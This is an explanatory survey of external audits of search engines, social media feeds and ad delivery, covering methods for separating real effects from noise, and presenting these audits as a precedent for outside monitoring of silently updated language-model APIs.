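# Algorithm Audits of Search Engines and Social Platforms as a Precedent for Monitoring Language Models

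## What is an external algorithm audit, and how does it resemble monitoring a language model?

An external algorithm audit is a test of an automated system by people who neither run it nor see its code. They send the system chosen inputs, record the outputs and draw conclusions from the pattern. Since the early 2010s, academics, journalists and companies have tested search engines, social media feeds and online advertising this way. Outsiders are in much the same position with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A company runs the model on its own machines, customers reach it over the internet, and the company can change it without telling them.

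*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park et al., 2021) defines an audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm to infer its hidden workings and its possible effects on people. An auditor studies the system, whereas a company running an A/B test studies its users by showing them two versions of a page to see how they react. A test suite gives a pass or fail for each case, but an audit leads to a conclusion about the whole system that no single output could support. Unlike ordinary testers, auditors work from outside the company, often without its consent, though the company bears some of the cost because the queries run on its servers.

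Not every audit is external. Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* that platforms also audit their own algorithms. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit with access to internal systems. Panigutti and colleagues add that most published methods assume no such access.

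### Origins in tests of discrimination

Algorithm auditing grew out of field experiments on discrimination. The conference paper *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces these experiments to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised audits to detect racial discrimination by landlords. Lecture slides from Penn HCI, a human-computer interaction group, begin the history a decade earlier, with British anti-discrimination law.

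Some audits used hired testers who applied for a job or a mortgage in person. Two testers always differ in more than race or sex, which makes it hard to tell what caused any difference in treatment, so other researchers sent letters instead. In a classic study that Metaxa and colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and varied the names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

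Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, applied the design to software. In 2012 she searched Google for her own name and saw an ad hinting at an arrest record, which she did not have. She then collected the ads that Google served for more than 2,000 real names, and found them up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest when the name was probably a Black person's. Metaxa and colleagues explain that advertisers may have targeted those names, or may have given Google several versions of the text and let its software pick whichever drew more clicks. Sweeney could not tell from her data which explanation was right.

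Algorithm audits also have a different target from housing audits. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. An audit of search is in practice an audit of Google, which had as much as 98% of the market in some countries when Sandvig and colleagues were writing. They concluded that algorithm audits are inherently oppositional, more like investigative reporting than a survey, and that powerful companies would organise against them.

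### Rankings, feeds and ad delivery

A search engine finds the pages that match a query and puts them in order. The order matters a great deal, as American Airlines learned from SABRE, the flight-booking system it ran for travel agents. Staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight listed, and the company tuned the display to favour its own flights. Sandvig and colleagues recount that the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that this advantage was the reason for building the system.

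A recommendation feed suggests content without a search query. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer, 2024) describes YouTube's recommendation process as probably having two steps, though YouTube has not published the details. Software selects candidate videos based on the user's history and context, then ranks them. Two people who open the same page can therefore see different lists.

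Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which people in an advertiser's requested audience see an ad. It can produce unequal results that nobody intended. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) cites research in which delivery software that minimised cost showed a job ad to fewer women.

### The five audit types

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs, and later authors have kept the list with small changes.

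| Type | What the auditor does | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm itself | The rules and goals that engineers wrote down | How the system behaves once it runs on real data |
| Noninvasive user audit | Asks users what they saw, or collects it with their agreement | What real people meet in ordinary use | Why they meet it, since nobody varied the inputs |
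| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and saves the results | What a service displays, in bulk | Why the results look as they do |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs automated accounts that imitate users | Whether changing one trait of an account changes what it receives | Whether real people receive the same |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits people to carry out set tasks | How results differ between people or places | A clean cause, where testers differ in more than one trait |

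Regulators have used the code audit, which seems the most direct method. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board ordered airline booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. Companies now guard their algorithms as trade secrets, and disclosure may also resolve less than one would hope. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, but expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. They ran data through the code and examined the output to find out, which is more or less an external audit.

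Noninvasive user audits that rely on memory have a different weakness, which is that people can misreport what they saw. Sandvig and colleagues note that surveys of other behaviour have shown error rates as high as 50% when researchers compared what people reported with what they did. A browser extension that saves the page avoids much of this error. A group of volunteers who use such an extension to share what a service shows them is called a user panel.

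Scraping suits descriptive questions. For example, a journalist at *The Atlantic* counted 76,897 micro-genres of film on Netflix by querying its web addresses one after another. A sock puppet, or simulated user, gives the researcher much more control, because two accounts can be identical except for the trait under study. Sandvig and colleagues found a rough forerunner of the crowdsourced audit among customers of the travel site Priceline, who pooled their hotel bids on a separate website and came to suspect that the "average bid" Priceline displayed was false.

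The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) adds a sixth type, the API audit. An application programming interface (API) is a channel that a company provides so that outside programs can send requests and receive data. Using an API avoids a known problem with scraping, which is that a small, routine change to a page's layout can break the collection tool. But the auditor gets only the data that the company chooses to offer through the API.

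### What auditors have studied

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising of the five designs they described, and doubted that the law would leave much room for simulated users. Most published audits have used methods other than crowdsourcing. In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) screened 3,590 papers published up to the end of 2024 and kept 176 peer-reviewed audits of platforms open to the public. Of these, 87 scraped platforms without any user profile, another 48 scraped while modelling users with particular traits or histories, usually through simulated users, and 32 used crowdsourcing. Ten repurposed the platforms' own functions, all to study ad delivery. Platforms ran three of the audits themselves, and one study examined open-source code.

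Fewer than five audits a year appeared before 2017, compared with more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024. Of the 176 audits, 78 covered search, 55 recommendation and 20 ad delivery. Google Search was included in 67 audits, 100 used data from the United States, and about three quarters worked in English. Most lessons from this literature are therefore about a few American platforms in one language, and they may not apply to other systems. Urman and colleagues also found 13 audits of generative AI, seven of which covered ChatGPT. They suspect an undercount, since people who evaluate such tools often do not call the work auditing.

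### What a served language model is

A company that serves a language model keeps it on its own computers and answers requests through an API. The customer's program sends a text (the prompt) and the name of the model the customer wants (the model identifier).

A model name can be a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which should stay fixed, or an alias, such as gpt-5, which the provider can point at a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that all of them offered dated or otherwise versioned identifiers, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently stood for. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Even with a dated name, outsiders have to trust the provider, because none of the nine gave them a way to check that the model answering a request is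 the one described in its published safety evaluation.

The chat product is separate from the API. A chatbot can wrap the model in standing instructions (the system prompt), safety filters, search tools and routing software that decides which model handles a question. None of the seven providers in the sample with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using. YouTube has a similar split between its website and its API. Lahsaini and colleagues ran their simulated users through the website because the API's suggestions are not personalised to individual users, so they could not have used them to answer their question.

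The same prompt can also get different answers. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and normally draws one at random. Customers can often reduce the variation by setting a parameter called temperature to zero or by fixing the random seed, but Abraham and Bucknall point out that neither control guarantees that the provider will still be serving the same snapshot later. Auditors can deal with the randomness by submitting each prompt many times. Facchini, who had models decide whether to invest in start-ups, built 216 versions of a founder's profile and submitted each one 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run of a model.

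Providers may also change a service without announcing it. Abraham and Bucknall call an undisclosed change a silent update if it materially affects what users get. A new safety filter or routing rule can qualify, even if the model itself stays the same. Facchini classifies changes by whether the identifier still refers to the same model. In version drift it does, but the provider serves the model differently, for instance with other default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that the identifier referred to. Google documented such a case in October 2026, when it began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A customer who kept using the old name would have had to read the documentation to know about the change.

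### Finding a harm and detecting a change

Metaxa and colleagues described platform algorithms as constantly changing, often without notice, with no record of what users had seen. That description also fits served language models. In both cases, an outsider queries a changing system whose owner has a stake in the result, since a search company would like its rankings to look neutral and a model provider would like last year's safety scores to seem current.

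A language model is easier to audit than a search engine in one respect. Search results change when the web changes, even if the search company alters nothing. A model without search tools doesn't draw on changing outside content, and each API call can start with no history from earlier calls. If an auditor sends the same prompt with the same settings and the answers change by more than chance would explain, the cause is most likely on the provider's side.

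A one-shot audit looks for a harm on one date, while a longitudinal audit repeats the same test over time to detect change. The longitudinal audit varies only the date and holds everything else fixed, including the name, which was the only thing the résumé experiment varied.

The finding of a one-time audit can be correct but soon out of date. Sandvig and colleagues recount that Benjamin Edelman, in work published in 2010, found that Google always listed its own health service first for health-related searches. After some publicity, Google changed its algorithm and the pattern stopped, so the finding no longer described Google's search results.

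Much of the platform literature addresses questions that a single audit can answer, such as whether a ranking misleads or an ad system discriminates. It is less clear how many of those audits were repeated, because Urman and colleagues coded method, platform, language and country but not repetition. Facchini states without qualification that fairness audits of language models happen only once. Regular auditing is an old idea, though. Sandvig and colleagues proposed a standing "algorithm observatory" that would audit platforms routinely, and the Ada Lovelace Institute remarked that some of its six methods may amount to monitoring rather than a single audit.

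A test designed to detect change can look quite unlike one designed to detect harm. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities each model gave to a single token, a word or piece of a word, and did not judge the answers. Each test took only 28 tokens of input and 20 of output. The results suggested that undisclosed changes were pervasive. Such a test is cheap enough to run all year, but a shift in those probabilities does not reveal whether the model has become more biased or less safe. Finding that out requires repeating the expensive audit, with thousands of calls, and knowing how much two identical runs on the same day would differ.

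## How did auditors tell real differences in search results from noise?

Two people who type the same words into Google often get different results. In the early 2010s this raised fears about personalisation, where a search engine chooses results to suit the person searching. The writer Eli Pariser warned of a "filter bubble" in which people see only what an algorithm predicts they will want. In one of his examples, from the Egyptian revolution, some people who searched for "Tahrir Square" got news of the protests and others got links to travel agencies. The example doesn't show why the results differed, because the users may have searched at different times or from different places, and even one person who repeats a search can get different results.

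Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, worked out how to separate personalisation from these other causes. The paper expands a version published in 2013, adding Bing and DuckDuckGo. All the data come from autumn 2012 and spring 2013, so the numbers apply to the search engines of that time, but the method has dated less.

### Sources of noise and their controls

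In the basic experiment, the researchers created several accounts that differed in one trait, had each account run the same queries once a day, and compared the results. But at least five things besides that trait can make two lists of results differ.

| Source of noise | Why results differ | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Index updates | The search engine keeps revising its record of the web | Every account runs the same query at the same moment |
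| Data centres that disagree | Copies of the index in different places do not quite match | All queries go to one fixed server address |
| Location | The search engine infers a user's location from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection | All queries come from one subnet, a block of neighbouring IP addresses |
| Carry-over | The previous query influences the results of the next one | Each account waits 11 minutes between queries |
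| A/B tests | Some accounts may fall into a test group and others not | A duplicate control measures whatever noise remains |

The team chose the 11-minute wait after a small experiment. They searched for "test" in one browser, waited, and then searched for "touring". In another browser they searched only for "touring". When the wait was shorter than ten minutes, the two lists of results for "touring" shared on average only seven results out of ten, because Google had mixed pages about Turing tests into the first list. The effect disappeared with longer waits. Other pairs of queries showed the same carry-over on Google, but the team found none on Bing or DuckDuckGo.

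Outsiders can't switch off a company's A/B tests, so the team measured the noise those tests cause. To test whether gender affected results, for example, they set up four accounts: one male, one female, one "other" and a second female account. The two female accounts had the same settings and did the same things at the same time, so any difference between their results had to be noise. The second female account is the duplicate control, and the difference between the pair is the noise floor. A difference between the male and female accounts counts as personalisation only if it exceeds that floor. This method requires one extra account per experiment, and it also measures noise from sources nobody has thought of.

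Comparing two identical accounts can still miss a fault that affects both. Hannák and colleagues rented 22 machines in an Amazon data centre in Virginia and found that nine were getting links to British websites. All nine were in one block of IP addresses, which Google had apparently placed in the United Kingdom by mistake. Two identical accounts inside that block would have matched each other but differed from those outside it. The researchers found the problem by inspecting the results by hand, and stopped using Amazon's machines for their experiments.

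### How to measure the difference between two lists

Hannák and colleagues used two measures, one for which links appear and one for their order. The Jaccard index divides the number of links that two lists share by the number of distinct links in both lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links in any order). If two top-ten lists share nine links, each also has one link that the other lacks. That makes 11 distinct links, so the index is 9/11, or about 0.82. Published figures are easy to misread because the index is lower than the share of links the lists have in common, which here is 0.9. An average of 0.91, for example, could mean that half the queries had one link replaced and the other half had none.

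Kendall's tau measures order. It takes every possible pair of links and checks whether both lists put the two in the same order. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are n links, then:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. In the invented example, the nine shared links form 36 pairs. If two neighbouring links swap places and nothing else moves, 35 pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (35 − 1)/36, or about 0.94.

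The Jaccard index and tau can have very different amounts of noise. In a week-long pilot on Google, two browsers with the same set-up received almost exactly the same links (average Jaccard index 0.998) but in a noticeably different order (average tau 0.88). An auditor who looked only at order, without a duplicate browser for comparison, could have mistaken this noise for personalisation.

The last step is to subtract the noise from the measured difference. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a test account and its control have an average Jaccard index of 0.82 over a hundred queries, a difference of 0.18. The control and its duplicate average 0.95, a difference of 0.05. Subtracting the two leaves 0.13 that noise does not explain. If the control and its duplicate had also averaged 0.82, the audit would have found no effect. The subtraction is approximate because noise and personalisation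 can displace the same link, and a real audit also needs a statistical test to rule out chance.

### What was left after subtracting the noise

To measure how much personalisation real people got, Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and 100 with Bing accounts through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant's browser ran 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each search, the server had two fresh accounts run the same query at the same time as controls. The researchers counted how often a participant's result at a given rank differed from a control's, then subtracted how often the two controls differed from each other. The remainder, their estimate of personalisation, averaged 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing.

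The Google figure is less certain than the Bing one. Google refused encrypted searches that came through such a server, so the participants' searches were unencrypted while the controls' were encrypted. Google said it turned off some personalisation for unencrypted searches, which would make the 11.7% figure too low. But the lack of encryption also changed the results a little by itself, which would make the figure too high. In the pilot, the results from an encrypted and an unencrypted browser had a Jaccard index of 0.95, compared with 0.998 for two encrypted browsers. The team judged this effect smaller than the noise, which is true of the order of the links but not of which links appeared.

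The most personalised Google queries included the names of shops, such as "gap" and "home depot", and the least personalised included factual questions such as "what is gout". The researchers read through the most personalised results and found that location explained most of the differences. Participants got results for shops in different places, even though Google received all their searches from the same IP address.

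To find out which traits mattered, the team used simulated users, whose whole history they knew. These accounts ran 120 queries every day for 30 days, drawn from Google's list of popular searches and a health website. The researchers varied the browser, operating system, age, gender, location, login status and past activity. Only login status and IP address produced differences above the noise floor. On Google, logging in changed the order of the links but hardly changed which ones appeared. Location changed the links themselves, with an average Jaccard index between places of 0.91 on Google and 0.87 on Bing. DuckDuckGo gave practically the same results everywhere, which was a useful check on the method because it promises not to personalise.

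Past activity had no measurable effect, which surprised the researchers. In one test, each account ran 24 news searches a day for a month and clicked only on links to its assigned news website, but the site did not rise in the account's results. In *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization*, Hoang, Spognardi and colleagues (2015) reused most of these controls and trained Google accounts on the names of players and coaches from two Milan football clubs. Vague queries such as "next match" sometimes gave different results afterwards, but the differences were unrelated to either club.

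These null results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. Hannák and colleagues acknowledge that they could detect personalisation but not prove its absence, because they tested a limited set of traits and queries. Results for a month-old account may also differ from those for an account somebody has used for years.

The study also shows why auditors need to run the searches they are comparing at the same time. When the same account ran the same query on two consecutive days, the two lists of results had a Jaccard index of about 0.9, a difference about as large as the effect of location. An auditor who searched from Massachusetts on Monday and from California on Tuesday could not have told whether the results differed because of the location or the day.

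Noise also varies within a single search engine, by rank and by type of query. The top result was the most stable, and changes became more frequent further down, peaking at the seventh result on Google and the eighth on Bing. Political queries returned more new results from day to day than factual ones. An auditor therefore has to measure noise on the same queries and ranks as the effect being studied.

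### Hundreds of simulated users

Hannák and colleagues ran their scripts on one machine. *Scaling up Search Engine Audits* (Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman, 2021) describes what worked and what went wrong when the researchers used hundreds of machines. They collected data 15 times from February 2020 to May 2021, with 20 to 720 simulated users each time. They covered eight search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, the Russian engine Yandex, and the Chinese engines Baidu, Sogou and So.

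Each simulated user was a Chrome or Firefox browser on a rented Amazon machine. A browser extension typed the query, scrolled down and clicked through the text, news, image and video results. All the browsers began each search in the same minute and started a new one every seven minutes. To avoid carry-over, the extension deleted cookies and other browsing data after each query, which replaced the 11-minute wait. The team ran several machines with different IP addresses under the same conditions, extending the duplicate control from a pair to a group.

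In the most complete collection, 360 simulated users saved about 3,173 pages every seven minutes. The researchers judged each collection by its coverage, the share of simulated users in a given condition that saved at least one page of results. Coverage was usually above 80%, but some of the failures were severe:

- Yandex limited the number of searches from each IP address and then demanded captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. In one collection its coverage for text results was 5% in Chrome and 1% in Firefox.
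- Google detected the Chrome users more often than the Firefox ones. In the same collection, coverage of Google's text results was 30% in Chrome and 99% in Firefox.
- The collection with 720 simulated users overloaded the researchers' own server. Coverage for Google in Chrome fell from 96% for text results to 15% for images.
- Search engines sometimes replaced the query. One changed "protesta", the Spanish word for protest, to "protestant".

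Such failures shrink the sample and can also bias comparisons. If a search engine blocks most Chrome users but hardly any Firefox users, the audit compares a small and perhaps unusual group of Chrome users with nearly all the Firefox users. A duplicate control would not reveal this, because two Chrome users that both got through might receive identical results.

Ulloa and colleagues recommend moving each simulated user from one search engine to the next during a collection. Any distortion caused by a particular IP address is then spread across the engines, and a crashed machine removes the same amount of data from each. Each engine also receives fewer searches from any one address, so captchas appear less often. Because search engines change their page layouts without warning, the team advises testing the software before every collection and saving the whole page, so that researchers can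 still extract the results if the layout has changed.

### Audits that followed search results over time

Index updates are noise when researchers compare accounts, but they are part of what researchers want to observe in a longitudinal audit. For *Search Media and Elections* (2019), Metaxa, Park and colleagues searched Google every day for the names of all candidates for US federal office in the six months before the 2018 elections, and collected more than four million links. Partisan trends in the results were largely similar for candidates of the two main parties, but the results for incumbents and their challengers differed substantially.

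*Novelty in news search* (2022), a longitudinal audit of news searches about the 2020 US election, cites a 2019 analysis, apparently this one, as finding that daily results were fairly stable. Some of the shifts suggested causes inside Google, such as a monthly synchronisation of its servers. Such causes are hard to confirm from outside, because a candidate's results may change when a newspaper publishes a story or when Google alters its ranking, and a duplicate account would receive the new results in either case. A shift in many unrelated queries on the same day suggests more strongly that Google changed something, and commercial indices of daily ranking change are based on that reasoning.

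A long series can also test an older finding on new queries. In *Searching for Elected Officials*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran daily searches for members of the US House of Representatives from all 435 congressional districts and Washington, DC, between September and December 2020, collecting 20.1 million pages of results. Searches for the same member on the same day gave similar results from different places, whereas location was one of the two traits that mattered in 2012 and 2013. The findings are compatible because the best answer to a search for a shop depends on the city, while the best answer to a search for a politician mostly does not. The older figure should therefore not be quoted as the effect of location on Google in general.

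### AI-written answers

Google now places an AI Overview above the ordinary results for many queries. A version of Google's Gemini language model writes this summary, which includes links to sources. AI Overviews add a new source of noise because the model's output varies even when the web and the index stay the same.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* by running each of 100 queries twice at the same time for every combination of two cities (Austin and Newark) and two devices (mobile and desktop). The table gives the average Jaccard index of the sources.

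| What differed between the two searches | Ordinary results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the noise floor) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| City | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Device | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| City and device | 0.67 | 0.55 |

Two identical searches differed by 0.34 in the sources of their AI Overviews, and searches from Austin and Newark differed by 0.36, so location accounts for about 0.02. Without the identical searches as a baseline, an auditor might have attributed the full 0.36 to location. The device accounts for more, at 0.11. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers queried through its API with web search on, was noisier, with a difference of 0.46 between identical runs.

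Ordinary results also look much noisier here than in the 2012 pilot, where the index was 0.998. This does not prove that Google has become less consistent, because the noise floor depends on the measuring method as well as the search engine. Grossman and colleagues collected their results through SerpAPI, a commercial scraping service, while the earlier team controlled the server address and the network.

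Grossman and colleagues also used the noise floor to check their tool, SerpAPI. They compared its results with those in a signed-in browser, using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. For AI Overviews, SerpAPI's results matched the browser's as closely as they matched each other (0.67 in both cases). For ordinary results, the scores were 0.79 against the browser and 0.81 against each other. Small changes in wording, such as "what is" to "what's", had a larger effect, lowering the overlap for AI Overviews from 0.69 to 0.49. The results of an audit that uses one phrasing per question may therefore reflect the phrasing more than the topic.

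Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, avoided some of these problems by comparing two answers on the same page. They ran 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. On 322 of the results pages, Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet, a passage taken from a website. The two answers were inconsistent on about a third of those pages, most often because they gave different numbers. Differences in time, location or account cannot explain the disagreement, since both answers came from a single search.

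This design has its own noise, because people had to decide what counted as inconsistent. Three coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Scraping could also introduce error. In 157 cases, the page's code contained an AI Overview that Google had hidden from users. These hidden answers were less relevant and less consistent than the visible ones, so an audit that scraped the code without checking what was visible would have made Google's answers look worse than the ones users saw.

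AI Overviews change a great deal over longer periods, but it is not always clear how much of the change is noise. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Many queries came up again on a later day, giving the researchers 17,867 pairs of searches to compare. In 96% of pairs, either both searches produced an AI Overview or neither did. When both produced one, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the cited links had an average Jaccard index of 0.157. But trending queries are about the news, which had changed between the two searches, and the study did not run duplicate searches at the same time to measure how much the answers would have differed anyway.

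*Don't Measure Once* (2026) repeated queries on AI search engines both across days and within 24 hours. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), the cited sources had a Jaccard index of about 0.34 to 0.42 from one day to the next, and about the same between runs within a single day. Most of the apparent daily change was therefore noise. Over longer gaps, there does seem to be real change. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches after about two months and found a 45% overlap in Google's ordinary links. The survey reports that the same study found 18% for AI Overviews. Both figures are far below the overlap Grossman and colleagues found for simultaneous searches, though the queries were different. The range of topics in the AI answers stayed largely the same, so audits of topics may stay valid longer than audits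 of sources.

The usual remedy for noise, as with other language models, is to repeat each query and report the spread. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI-written search answers on Reddit, found that answers drawing on small communities were much less reproducible than those drawing on large ones. *Don't Measure Once* suggests seven or eight repetitions per prompt, but that number comes from a small set of Swiss queries. Results also varied widely between its prompts, with source overlap above 0.8 for some and below 0.2 for others. The survey recommends repeating a query until the margin of error is small enough for the decision at hand.

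## What did simulated users reveal about social media feeds, and how long did the findings hold?

In a search audit, two accounts can send the same query at the same moment, but a social media feed has no query to hold constant. TikTok's For You page and YouTube's homepage select videos based on what an account has watched, liked and followed, so an auditor has to invent a history of behaviour for each simulated user as the input to the test. Much of the disagreement between feed audits comes from these invented histories.

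### How researchers build a simulated user

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, followed the usual steps on an unusually large scale. They wanted to know whether TikTok treated Democratic and Republican users alike before the presidential election. Every week for 27 weeks, they ran a new batch of accounts:

1. They created 21 accounts with common American names and ages between 22 and 24. Each account had its own Android phone, set to report a false location in New York, Texas or Georgia.
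2. On the first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party. The researchers had paired Democratic channels with Republican ones that had similar numbers of followers and likes.
3. For the next six days, the account watched up to 1,200 videos on its For You page while the researchers recorded what appeared.
4. Three language models read the transcripts and voted on whether each video was political, and which party it supported or attacked.
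5. The researchers compared the Republican accounts with the Democratic ones, and both with neutral accounts that had skipped the first day.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more videos favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side, mostly attacks on Democrats.

The skew appeared in all three states, but only 323 of 567 runs succeeded, and only about a quarter of the recommended videos had a transcript to label. Eight of the 12 Democratic starting channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may therefore partly reflect the type of channel rather than its party.

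The choice of control depends on the question. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested whether YouTube's buttons for rejecting a recommendation work. Each simulated user watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right, and then repeated a single action. Some clicked "Not interested" on recommended videos, some clicked "Dislike", and a control group only refreshed the homepage, to show whether the topic would fade without a button. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted homepage recommendations on average. No button made a significant difference to the recommendations beside a playing video, so a result for one part of YouTube may not hold for another.

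### How the script affects the result

An audit can miss personalisation altogether if its script gives the platform too weak a signal. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) asked whether left-leaning and right-leaning users see different comments under the same video. Their pilot accounts only watched partisan videos, which was not enough to give the For You page a clear political leaning. Had they used those accounts for the audit, they might have concluded that users' politics do not affect how TikTok ranks comments.

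Yan and Wu changed the script so that new accounts searched for partisan channels by name, such as Fox News or MSNBC, and watched 50 of their videos a day for three days. They then inspected each account's For You page and kept the 17 of 20 accounts whose recommendations matched the intended leaning. Both political groups saw nearly the same comments, but on some videos the order differed more between the groups than within them. Ibrahim and colleagues did produce partisan feeds through watching alone, but their accounts watched up to 400 videos in a day and used the phone app, while Yan and Wu's used the website.

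Some newer audits replace the fixed script with a language model. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a description of the user's interests, along with each video's transcript and caption. If the video suited the user, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it; otherwise, the account skipped it. On videos that people had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%. Using a language model lets an account react to videos that a list of hashtags would miss, but a real person is unlikely to like and bookmark every video that matches their views.

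On a real platform, auditors can't easily check how much such choices distort their results, because they don't know the true effect of the algorithm. For *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) therefore built an imitation of Twitter with their own ranking rule. They trained a model on volunteers' timelines to predict which tweets a person would like or retweet, then used real tweets to produce two feeds for each of 6,363 French accounts. One feed was ranked by predicted engagement and the other showed the newest tweets first, so any difference between them came from the ranking.

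The measured effect of ranking depended heavily on how many accounts a simulated user followed. With 10 to 100 followed accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the newest-first feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked feed. With a realistic number, the median ages were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. An audit whose simulated users followed few accounts would therefore have found that ranking made the median tweet two hours older, when the difference for typical users was closer to four hours. One earlier audit of Twitter used accounts that followed 55 to 59 others, while three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

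Longer sessions also narrowed the difference in tweet age between the newest-first and ranked feeds. The median tweet in the newest-first feed was 25 minutes old when simulated users read 10 tweets at a time and 67 minutes old when they read 50. In the ranked feed, it stayed at about 4.5 hours.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the political conclusion depended on how they grouped the users. Across all users, tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 70% more often in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed, which looks like a bias towards the right. Within each political group, the ranking mostly favoured politicians the users already agreed with. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from Communist members and 31% fewer from centrists, but they also saw more from some far-right politicians, who shared their hostility to elites.

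The imitation counts only likes and retweets, and its ranking does not adapt to what users do from one session to the next. These errors could therefore be much larger or smaller on the real platform.

### The dispute over YouTube

In 2018 and 2019, articles in *The New York Times* accused YouTube of leading viewers towards ever more extreme videos. *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with 100,000 simulated users. Each was a browser with no Google account logged in, which watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories. The researchers recorded its homepage and then had it play the "up next" video 20 times in a row.

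To score the politics of a video, they looked at the people who had mentioned it on Twitter and counted how many well-known left-wing figures (L) and right-wing figures (R) those people followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The score runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). YouTube recommended videos that matched the account's politics. The first homepage video was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right accounts.

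The audit found much less evidence that recommendations led towards extremism. The average slant along the chain of "up next" videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the very-right ones. The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. That share is small, but 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

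An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), drew the stronger conclusion that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". Both versions report the same 9,930,110 training videos, so the softer conclusion came from a revised analysis or wording rather than a new experiment.

Auditors also disagree about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues saw signs of a bias to the right. Even for accounts trained on centrist videos, the first homepage recommendation was right or very right 44% of the time and centrist 30% of the time. An audit with 360 simulated users, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reached the opposite conclusion. Those users had Google accounts, and the researchers used a different political classification, so the disagreement could come from either of those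 choices or from YouTube itself.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argued that audits of this kind lack a necessary comparison. When a simulated user follows the recommendations and ends up watching partisan videos, the algorithm is responsible only if a similar person choosing freely would have watched something less partisan.

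The team had browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans, and selected 125 YouTube histories from it, mostly of people who watched far-right videos. For each history, four simulated users watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all four. Then they split up for another 60 videos. One continued with what the real person had watched next. The other three followed fixed rules: play the "up next" video, pick a random video from the sidebar, or pick a random one from the homepage. The researchers called these three "counterfactual bots", and estimated the effect of the person's own taste by subtraction:

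preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the rule-follower's videos

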